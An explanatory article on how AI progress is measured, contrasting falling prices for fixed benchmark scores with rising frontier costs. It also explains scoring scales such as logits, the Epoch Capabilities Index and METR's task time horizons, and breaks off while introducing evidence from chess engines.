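# Measuring AI progress: performance trends and cost trends

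## What can be measured when AI improves

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT or Claude. Researchers usually track AI progress by testing each new model on a fixed set of tasks and plotting its score against its release date. They can also plot the cost of reaching a given score, or the score achievable for a given sum. These curves have different shapes even though they describe the same models, and in 2026 some of them moved in opposite directions.

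In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored a record 66 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. It cost $3.76 per task to run, while the previous leader, Claude Opus 5, had scored 63 at $2.34 per task, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles the index. Meanwhile, older levels of performance had become very cheap. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of work at the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) examined the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. By their estimate, it fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

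The price of a given level of AI performance was falling, while the price of using the best AI was rising. A firm that wants its invoices sorted benefits from the falling price, but a laboratory whose problem only the newest model can solve has to pay the rising one. Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is improving, and about whether it will undercut human workers, arises because people are thinking of different trends. The right trend to measure therefore depends on the question.

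### Benchmarks, tokens and the bill for a task

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. On GPQA Diamond, the score is the share of questions answered correctly. An index such as the one above averages several benchmarks, and its numbers can be compared only within one version of the index. Eight days after Fable 5.1 scored 66, Artificial Analysis listed the same model at 53 because the index now used a different set of tests. The cost per task, which also depends on the tests, rose from $3.76 to $7.63.

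An AI model needs computing power for training and for inference. Training produces the model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model, which uses computing power every time somebody asks a question. The cost given in a benchmark report is nearly always the cost of inference.

Models read and write text in tokens. The investment firm BOND cites OpenAI's figure that 100 tokens are about 75 English words. Software developers buy inference through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send text to the model and get text back. The seller charges per million tokens, and output tokens cost more than input tokens. For instance, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, as listed in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

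The bill for one question is the number of tokens times the price of each. Suppose a model at $10 per million output tokens writes 30,000 tokens before it settles on an answer:

30,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.30

At $2 per million tokens, a 500-token question adds a tenth of a cent. If another model with the same prices answered in 300 tokens, its output would cost three tenths of a cent, a hundredth as much.

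A reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of working before it answers, can produce 30,000 tokens, or more than 20,000 words, for one exam question. The buyer pays for the working as well as the answer, so Artificial Analysis counts reasoning tokens in its cost per task, along with input and answer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, enables models to do new tasks largely by letting them make productive use of longer outputs. The effect on cost was already visible in 2025 figures from the news item *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, in which testing 12 reasoning models cost around $5,200, or some $430 each, and testing more than 80 non-reasoning models cost around $2,400, or $30 or less each.

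The price per token can be a poor guide to the cost of a task. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had the same list prices, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and they tied on the Intelligence Index. Yet Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Astra wrote about 27,000 output tokens per task, which cost roughly $1.35, while Fable 5.1 wrote about 78,000, which cost roughly $3.90. Input tokens account for most of the remaining cost.

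Input is a small part of the cost in the exam example, but it becomes significant when a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools such as a file system or a web browser. At each step, the model has to process the growing record of its own work again. Sellers discount this repeated text, known as cached input. Artificial Analysis estimates that when Anthropic cut its cached input price from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens, the cost of a task on Fable 5.1 fell by about $1.40. At a saving of 75 cents per million tokens, that implies nearly 1.9 million cached tokens in an average task. Even so, Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than its predecessor, Fable 5, because it wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens.

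The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token, so a cut in token prices does not by itself show whether the task became cheaper. For example, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reported record scores in November and token prices 20% lower than the previous generation's, but the change in the cost of a given job also depends on how many tokens the new model uses for it.

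Most current models have an effort setting, which controls how much they write before answering, so a single model can appear as several points on a chart of score against cost. Fable 5.1's five settings scored from 58 to 66 on the September 1 version of the index, with an elevenfold difference in output tokens.

### Five quantities from one table

Imagine a market with only three models, whose prices never change after release. The figures are invented.

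| Model | Release | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2024 | 50% | $1.00 |
| B | January 2025 | 70% | $3.00 |
| C | January 2026 | 60% | $0.10 |

Frontier performance is the best score available at a given date. In the example, it starts at 50%, rises to 70% with model B, and stays there because model C does not beat that score. AI progress is usually plotted this way, and the curve shows what AI can do regardless of cost. A frontier model is one that holds the best score at its date.

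An employer with a routine job in mind needs a different measure, the fixed-performance price, which is the lowest price at which any model reaches a given score at a given date. How much this price falls depends on the score, so any single figure for the fall in the price of AI reflects one chosen score or an average over several. A score of 50% costs $1.00 in 2024 and 2025 and $0.10 in 2026, a tenfold fall. A score of 60% has no price in 2024 because no model can reach it. It costs $3.00 in 2025, when the buyer has to use the stronger model B, and $0.10 in 2026, a thirtyfold fall in one year. The price of a 70% score does not fall at all.

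Fixed-budget performance is the best score obtainable for no more than a given cost per task. It is the measure that matters to a school or a small research group that cannot raise its budget. With $1.00 per task, the buyer gets a score of 50% in 2024 and 2025, and 60% in 2026.

Frontier cost is the cost per task, or per benchmark run, of getting the best score available at the time. It rises from $1.00 to $3.00 and stays there until another model matches or beats B.

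Total spending is what a company or the industry spends on AI computing in a given period. The table of models isn't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how much people use each model. Suppose a company runs one million tasks on A in January 2024, one million on A and one million on B in January 2025, and two million on B and 20 million on C in January 2026. Its monthly bill rises from $1 million to $4 million to $8 million.

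| Quantity | January 2024 | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier performance | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Fixed-performance price of a 50% score | $1.00 | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Fixed-performance price of a 60% score | none | $3.00 | $0.10 |
| Fixed-budget performance at $1.00 per task | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Frontier cost per task | $1.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Total spending in the month | $1 million | $4 million | $8 million |

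Model B was a breakthrough on the frontier curve but did not help a buyer with only a dollar to spend. Model C helped that buyer, even though it set no record. By January 2026, C scores higher than A and costs less, so buyers have no reason to choose A. B and C together form the price-performance Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beats on score without costing more.

Real markets are messier because rivals match one another's scores within weeks. When GPT-6 Astra tied Fable 5.1, frontier performance did not change, but frontier cost fell by more than half. Twenty days later, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored one point below Astra at $0.72 per task instead of $3.26, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026). Strictly, that release did not change the price of Astra's score, but it cut the price of a score one point lower by more than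 three quarters.

Some publishers now show several of these quantities together. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* shows the highest score to date, the cost per task at fixed score levels and the capital expenditure of the large technology companies on one page. Spending at the top of the industry has risen sharply. Epoch AI, in *Our latest work*, put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Such totals cover training and research as well as inference, so they can rise sharply while every price in the table above falls.

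### Axes, doubling times and logarithms

A linear axis spaces values by their differences, so the step from $1 to $2 is as long as the step from $9 to $10. A logarithmic axis spaces them by their ratios, so the step from $1 to $10 is as long as the step from $10 to $100. A price that starts at $1.00 and falls 13-fold a year is 7.7 cents after one year and 0.6 cents after two. On a linear axis, its curve drops steeply and then looks almost flat, as if the price had stopped falling. On a logarithmic axis, it is a straight line because the price falls by the same factor every year.

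Logarithmic axes show steady rates of change as straight lines, but they make absolute amounts hard to see. A fall from $100 to $10 per task looks the same as a fall from one cent to a tenth of a cent, although the first saves $90 and the second saves less than a cent. Charts of AI progress often use a linear axis for scores and a logarithmic axis for prices, so lines with similar slopes on neighbouring charts may represent very different kinds of change.

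A quantity that grows by the same factor every year has a constant doubling time, and one that shrinks by the same factor every year has a constant halving time. For example, spending that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. In general, the doubling time in years is ln 2 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

The literature on AI prices reports price declines in at least three units. Roodman and Bye give a quarterly percentage, a fall of 47%. That leaves 53% of the price after one quarter and 0.53⁴, or about 7.9%, after four, which is a 12.7-fold fall that they round to 13-fold per year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) gives yearly factors directly, a 5- to 10-fold fall. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses log points, as economists often do, and reports a fall of 0.51 a year. A log point here is a change of one in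 the natural logarithm, so a fall of 0.51 leaves e^(−0.51), or 60%, of the price. Log points can be added across periods. A 47% fall is 0.635 log points, so four such quarters make 2.54, whereas adding the percentages would give a meaningless 188%.

| Rate as published | Factor per year | Fall per year | Fall per quarter | Log points per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 log points a year (Zhu) | 1.7 | 40% | 12% | 0.51 | 16 months |
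| 5-fold a year (Gundlach and colleagues, low end) | 5 | 80% | 33% | 1.61 | 5 months |
| 47% a quarter (Roodman and Bye) | 12.7 | 92% | 47% | 2.54 | 3 months |

These rows show different quantities measured over different periods. Zhu tracked the price per token at constant capability, and the other two works tracked the cost of reaching benchmark scores.

Yearly rates can also mislead when they are calculated from an unusual example or a short period. The GPQA Diamond example from the beginning was a 725-fold fall in about 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, far above the average of 13-fold that the same article reports. In an extreme case from November 2026, GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost, ten weeks after Astra's results appeared. That rate would amount to a fall of more than 10,000-fold over a full year, which is not a usable estimate.

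### The buyer's price and the provider's cost

"Cost" in this literature nearly always means what the buyer pays, and fixed-performance price, fixed-budget performance and frontier cost all use it in this sense. The provider's own costs are mainly chips, electricity and data centres, and its margin is what the buyer pays minus those costs.

A price can change because the seller's margin changes, even if the technology doesn't. If a company charges $1.00 for a task that costs it 20 cents to supply, and a new rival forces it to charge 25 cents, the price falls fourfold. Roodman and Bye give a similar effect as one possible reason why prices fall fastest just after a score first becomes available, since sellers can briefly charge a premium until competition and better technology remove it. Prices can also be kept low by subsidies. Nils Lehr, in a comment on their article, pointed out that AI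 companies make large losses with investors' money, so part of a low price may be a subsidy. Margins and subsidies make no difference to a buyer choosing a model today, but they matter for forecasts because a margin can only shrink so far and a subsidy may end.

Providers rarely publish what it costs them to supply a model, so researchers look for markets where prices should be close to costs. Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open-weight model, so none can charge much more than the cost of computing. Price trends for these models should therefore reflect technical change better than those for closed models, each of which has a single owner. This method is indirect and works only to the extent that open models improve in the same way as closed ones.

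Even the price a buyer pays can differ from the published figure. Zhu collected list prices, but notes that buyers may pay less through discounts for cached text, batch processing, committed use and enterprise contracts, and that these lower prices are mostly not public. One model in Zhu's data had three prices at release: the developer's discounted introductory price, the standard price recorded by an aggregator, and the prices charged by resellers.

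## How the choice of performance scale shapes the curve

AI performance, unlike price, has no agreed unit. Researchers express it as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, as points on an index, or as the length of the tasks it can complete. The same series of models can follow an S-curve in percentages, a straight line in index points, and an exponential in task length, so whether progress looks linear or exponential depends partly on the scale.

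### Why prices have growth rates and most scores do not

Progress is linear if the score rises by the same amount every year, which is meaningful only on a scale where equal steps represent equal amounts of performance. Progress is exponential if the score grows by the same percentage every year. That also requires a true zero, because the percentage depends on the score's distance from zero.

Money meets both conditions. A price of zero means the buyer pays nothing, and every extra dollar is the same amount of money. Converting prices from dollars to euros multiplies them all by the same factor, so a 13-fold fall in dollars is also a 13-fold fall in euros.

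Most capability scores meet neither condition. Researchers observe which tasks each model completes and can use this to rank the models. Suppose the record scores on a test in three successive years are 10, 20 and 30 points. Squaring the scores gives 100, 400 and 900, and taking base-10 logarithms gives 1, 1.30 and 1.48. The order of the models stays the same, but progress is steady in the original points, speeds up in the squares and slows down in the logarithms.

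Changing the scale can make any rising curve straight or exponential. If an analyst replaces each score with the date a model first reached it, the curve becomes a straight line, with one year of progress per year. Raising 2 to the power of that date gives an exponential. If the ranking were the only evidence, no shape would be more correct than another.

A model's lag in months is the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. In Epoch AI's capability data, for example, the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached a level in July 2026 that the best model had first passed in March, so it was about four months behind.

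The argument has a limit, because researchers know more about models than how they rank. A scale is justified if it tracks a quantity outside itself. Seismologists report earthquakes in magnitudes, and each whole step means about 32 times as much energy. A series of magnitudes can rise in a straight line while the energy rises exponentially. Both shapes are valid, because energy is meaningful on its own and converts to magnitude by a known formula. For AI, the outside quantities are human working time, computing power, money and success at real jobs.

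Another approach is to look for quantities that do not change with the scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that help to improve their successors. Its technology level, A, "has no natural units". Efficiency grows as A^η, and a second exponent, β, describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Replacing A with its square root doubles both exponents, so data cannot determine either of them separately. Their ratio stays the same, and Tadepalli's conditions for accelerating progress use such ratios.

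### Percentages and logits

A percentage score cannot exceed 100, so the curve of every benchmark that models master eventually flattens. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that scores get too close to the maximum to separate the best models.

On GPQA Diamond, the science exam from the previous section, the best score in Epoch AI's records rose from 54% in June 2024 to 84% in March 2025, but only to 87% by July. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score more than doubled between January and August 2025, from 11% to 25%. Somebody following only GPQA Diamond would have thought that progress stalled that spring, even though FrontierMath scores were rising quickly.

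Scores on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, have since risen from the bottom of the curve to the top. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of reasoning across many disciplines, are still rising. The best score was 8% in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025), and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 had access to tools, which may account for part of the rise.

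Analysts often correct for the plateau with the logit, ln(p/(1−p)), where p is the score as a fraction. The ratio p/(1−p) is the odds, or the number of right answers per wrong answer. The logit is 0 for a score of 50%, 2.20 for 90%, and 4.60 for 99%, so the nine-point gain from 90% to 99% counts for slightly more than the forty-point gain from 50% to 90%.

| Benchmark | Earlier score | Later score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in logits |
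|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 92.6 | 6.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2% (November 2026) | 66.2 | 3.5 |

The Tier 4 score rose about twice as fast as the Humanity's Last Exam score in percentage points and about three times as fast in logits. The more useful comparison depends on how the buyer uses the model's answers. A firm that has to find and repair every mistake cares about the error rate, and logits reflect its tenfold fall as the score rises from 90% to 99%. A firm that earns a fixed sum for each solved problem gains more from a forty-point rise in the middle of the scale than from those nine points.

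Logits are also very sensitive to small score differences near the top of the scale. On a 50-question test, going from 25 to 26 correct answers adds 0.08 logits, while going from 48 to 49 adds 0.71. A perfect score has no finite logit. If the answer key is wrong on one question, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 49, and its logit reflects the flaw in the test more than the model's ability.

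### An index with a conventional unit

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the plateau by combining benchmarks of different difficulty, nearly 40 of them at its launch, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. The method resembles item response theory, the statistics that testing bodies use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

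score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. A computer searches for the combination of abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fits all the recorded scores. A benchmark counts as hard if able models do badly on it; as Epoch AI explains, nobody sets the difficulties by hand. Models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took tests in common with them.

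C and D appear in the formula only as a difference, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction. Doubling them all and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. The scale's zero and unit are therefore conventions, which Epoch AI set by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. This puts GPT-5's score 15% higher, but if the two models had been assigned 30 and 50 points, the same test results would put it 67% higher.

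Even a straight line on the index depends on how one writes the formula. Let A = e^C and B = e^D. Then

score = A^α / (A^α + B^α)

This version predicts the same score as the usual one for every model on every benchmark. But when C rises by a fixed number of points each year, A grows by a fixed factor, so progress that is linear in C is exponential in A. The usual version has a practical advantage. As long as the formula describes the scores well, equal steps on the ECI have a consistent meaning, because each additional point of C multiplies the odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^α.

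Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the models that set ECI records. The frontier rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. The two lines cover different stretches of the index, about 123 to 136 for the non-reasoning models and 137 to 162 for the reasoning models. If each point above 137 represented less than half as much capability as a point below it, the difference in speed would disappear. The reasoning models would still be ahead, because their line stood at 144 in February 2025, compared with 136 for the non-reasoning models.

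The straight line also depends on which models are in the data. In autumn 2026, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, examined internal records at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times). On an ECI-type index, Anthropic's rate of progress was about 1.9 times the earlier rate once the data included recent unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can check only part of this. The ratio of the two rates does not depend on the index's zero or unit, but it does assume that a one-point gain represents the same amount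 of progress at 160 as at 145.

Saturation affects the index too, though less visibly. In the formula, the slope of the score against ability at a score of p is αp(1−p), which is 0.25α at 50% and about 0.05α at 95%, so near the top a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in score. In a toy model from *A benchmark is a sensor*, a score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 fixed a model's ECI to within about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% fixed it only to within about 4. The exact figures rest on very simplified assumptions, but the roughly fivefold ratio follows from the slope. An index stays precise at the frontier only if someone keeps adding harder benchmarks.

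On November 4, 2026, Epoch AI replaced the index's fitting method with a Bayesian model, which it says provides better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. The earlier method found one best value for each ability and estimated uncertainty by refitting the index to resampled data. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an outside reconstruction, explains that a Bayesian fit draws many complete sets of plausible values. This helps when two models' intervals overlap. In the September data, Claude Fable 5 had a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8 and GPT-5.5 Pro had one of 159.0 to 164.9, but these intervals do not show how likely it is that Fable 5 was stronger. With a Bayesian fit, an analyst can estimate that probability by counting the draws in which Fable 5 scores higher. The new method changes the treatment of uncertainty but does not give the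 index a natural zero or unit.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures capability in terms of human working time, which is external to the benchmark. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

The procedure starts with 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take a person from about a second to 30 hours. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, make timed attempts at the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026)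 points out that 29% of the tasks have no valid measurement and that METR uses a value from an expert for these.

An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and an automatic check passes or fails each attempt. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, and β describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6 would have an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

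The time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI can complete, though people often take it for the time that an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Difficulty is measured by how long a task takes people who are new to it, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. The measure does not include the cost of the agent's attempts. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent does not necessarily have an even chance on each one. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

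METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. For models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted the points much better than a straight line. In January 2026, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with a larger set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. The estimate for the whole series, which begins in 2019, stayed at about 196 days.

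By then the strongest models could complete nearly all the tasks. Only 5 of the 31 long tasks had measured human completion times, and METR came to consider time horizons above 16 hours unreliable. In November 2026 it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). The new tasks include some that are much longer and some that are more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, and the doubling time of the original plot is four months.

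The doubling time is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In a March 2026 analysis of its own assumptions, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate to about 7 hours. The estimate also fell, to 9 hours, when METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which made the fitted curve shallower and moved its 50% point to longer tasks. Changing those failures to passes made the curve steeper and moved the 50% point back towards shorter tasks.

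*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is mostly because doubling the time for every task would double every horizon and leave the doubling time the same. The trend would change only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. That could happen if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. The recorded times for those tasks would then be too short for an ordinary professional, and the true horizons would be growing faster than the measured ones.

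### How a straight line and an exponential describe the same models

The ECI rises in a straight line and the time horizon rises exponentially. No contradiction follows, as a little algebra shows. Let C be a model's ability on an index like the ECI, and suppose that it completes half of the tasks whose difficulty D equals C. Suppose also that difficulty goes up by k points each time the human working time t doubles:

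D = c + k log₂ t

The time horizon h is the value of t at which D equals C, so

log₂ h = (C − c)/k, or h = 2^((C − c)/k)

If k points on the ECI correspond to one doubling of the time horizon h, and the ECI score C rises by g points a year, then h doubles every k/g years. Linear growth in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in hours. With C rising by 14 points a year and h doubling every 131 days, or 0.36 years, k would be about 5. This estimate is rough because the two trends come from different tasks and different periods.

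The following example uses invented figures and the same exchange rate of five points per doubling. The percentage comes from a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.15.

| Model | Index | Benchmark score | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 5% | 4 minutes |
| 2 | 130 | 18% | 16 minutes |
| 3 | 140 | 50% | 1 hour 4 minutes |
| 4 | 150 | 82% | 4 hours 16 minutes |
| 5 | 160 | 95% | 17 hours 4 minutes |

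If the models appear at equal intervals, the index rises in a straight line, the benchmark score follows an S-curve and the time horizon grows exponentially, even though all three columns contain the same information about the models.

The exponential comes from the assumption that difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time. If every additional hour added the same amount of difficulty, the formula would be D = c + kt, and a linear index would produce a linear time horizon. Researchers can test which assumption is right by comparing how long tasks take people with how often AI models fail at them.

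Nguyen and Fithian made this comparison with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated the relation between human time and difficulty from the data instead of assuming that it was logarithmic. The relation was close to logarithmic over most of the range, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart.

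They also plotted the models' abilities as estimated from the pattern of passes and failures, without converting them into human time. After a simple rescaling, these abilities almost coincided with METR's time horizons on a logarithmic axis. This is good evidence that, for software tasks, METR's exponential is more than an artefact of measuring in hours.

The relation between human time and AI success may not hold elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect it to continue for longer tasks, and METR itself found only a weak relation in video understanding. A time horizon could still be calculated in such a field, but it would be a poor guide to what the model can do.

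### Scales that measure a saving

Some scales have a natural zero and unit because they count a resource that the AI saves. TasteVal (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of eight open-ended AI research tasks, uses such a scale. Each model designs experiments and draws conclusions, but the same coding agent runs the experiments for every model, so differences in coding skill matter less. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared each model with the best expert attempt on each task.

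Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that the leading model at that time was about a quarter as efficient as the experts. A doubling on this scale means that the same computing budget produces twice as much progress on the task. Relabelling the scores, as one can with an index, would remove that meaning.

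Like the fixed-performance price, the saving depends on the result the buyer wants. A model that needs a tenth of an expert's computing power to reach a modest result may need just as much as the expert to reach an excellent one, or may never reach it. TasteVal's growth rate therefore has a clear unit, but it applies only to eight tasks and the level of results reached on them, and it covers less than a year.

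### Scores against real work

If a scale tracks something beyond its own tests, models with equal scores should be about equally useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, a November 2026 Epoch AI report by Kelly Hong, provides a test of this. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

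These tasks come from a single research group and were graded by its own staff, so the 17-point gap may not carry over to a bank or a hospital. Still, a gap this large is a reason not to treat models that tie on the ECI as equally useful. The index combines dozens of benchmarks into one number, so two models with different strengths can get the same score. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits ability into four parts for this reason. It estimates that the best models were reaching the level of a skilled generalist in agentic work around summer 2026, while human experts still led in fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

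The scoring rule matters here as much as it does on a benchmark. None of the six models met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task, so a chart of the share of tasks done to that standard would show zero for every model, while a chart of the average grade would show some models most of the way to the standard. The average grade would be the relevant measure for an employer who can use a good draft, and the share would be the relevant one for an employer who wants to hand over the whole job. That share could stay at zero for years and then rise quickly as models cross the threshold.

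The models were weak at work that is seldom scored automatically. In research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and reward far more easily when a computer can check the answer, so scales built from checkable tasks probably overstate how fast AI is improving at work that needs judgement.

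## Why steady gains can require exponentially rising cost

Performance often rises with the logarithm of cost, so every tenfold increase in spending adds about the same number of points. A buyer who relies on spending alone must keep multiplying the budget to get steady gains. Meanwhile, better methods and cheaper chips lower the price of any given score. One equation can describe both effects and explain how the same models can produce a straight-line rise in scores, an exponential fall in the price of a given score, and an exponential rise in spending.

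### Score, cost and time in one equation

Let S be the score on an unbounded scale such as the ECI, C the cost per task in dollars, and t the time in years. Suppose that, apart from a constant that sets the starting score,

S = a·log₁₀(C) + b·t

The coefficient a is the number of points a buyer gains by spending ten times as much on the same day, and b is the number gained by waiting a year and spending the same amount. b includes the effects of everything that increases the points a dollar of inference can buy, including better training, cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

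If the cost stays fixed, only the second term changes, so fixed-budget performance rises by b points a year.

If the score stays fixed, the changes in the two terms must cancel. The second term adds b points each year, so log₁₀(C) must fall by b/a over the same period. The fixed-performance price therefore falls by a factor of 10^(b/a) a year.

At the frontier, both terms can rise. If frontier cost grows by a factor of 10^g a year, log₁₀(C) rises by g, and the best score rises by

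b + a·g

points a year. Buyers would have gained the b points anyway, and they paid for the other a·g points by spending more per task.

Here is an invented example with a = 10, b = 10 and g = 0.5, starting from a score of 100 at $1 per task.

| Year | Frontier score | Frontier cost per task | Best score for $1 | Price of a score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1.00 | 100 | $1.00 |
| 1 | 115 | $3.16 | 110 | $0.10 |
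| 2 | 130 | $10.00 | 120 | $0.01 |
| 3 | 145 | $31.62 | 130 | $0.001 |

The price of a fixed score falls 10-fold a year, while frontier cost rises about 3.2-fold. The frontier score rises 15 points a year, and a third of that gain comes from higher spending.

On ordinary axes, the frontier score rises in a straight line. The price of a score of 100 drops steeply and then flattens just above zero, while the frontier cost rises faster and faster. The score that $1 buys also rises in a straight line, but more slowly, so it falls further behind the frontier. It reaches 130 points one year after the frontier does, and 145 points a year and a half after.

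Now suppose that buyers stop raising their spending after year 2, so g falls to zero and frontier cost stays at $10. The frontier score still rises in a straight line, but by 10 points a year instead of 15, and reaches 140 in year 3. The price of a score of 100 keeps falling 10-fold a year, so someone tracking only prices would miss the slowdown at the frontier.

The frontier curve alone cannot reveal how much of the progress came from spending. If a were 20 and b were 5, the frontier would still gain 15 points a year with the same growth in cost. But two thirds of the gain would come from spending, and prices would fall only 1.8-fold a year. Prices supply the missing information, because dividing the bought part of the gain by the whole gives

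a·g / (b + a·g) = g / (b/a + g)

Both g and b/a are rates of change in cost, so an analyst can estimate the share without choosing a unit of capability, if the logarithmic relation holds. In the first example, b/a is 1 and g is 0.5, so the share is one third.

### The evidence from chess

Chess engines provide a long record for testing that relation. Their strength is usually given as an Elo rating, which depends on results against rated opponents. A player rated 200 points above the opposition should score about 75%. *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society* (2012) describes a nearly linear rise in the strongest engines' ratings, from around 1500 in the mid-1960s to about 3200 in 2011. Computing power grew exponentially over the same period.

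The way an engine searches helps explain this. Suppose each player always has 10 possible moves. An engine that looks four moves ahead has to consider 10,000 positions, and one that looks six moves ahead, a million. Each further move multiplies the work by ten, so search depth rises with the logarithm of computing power.

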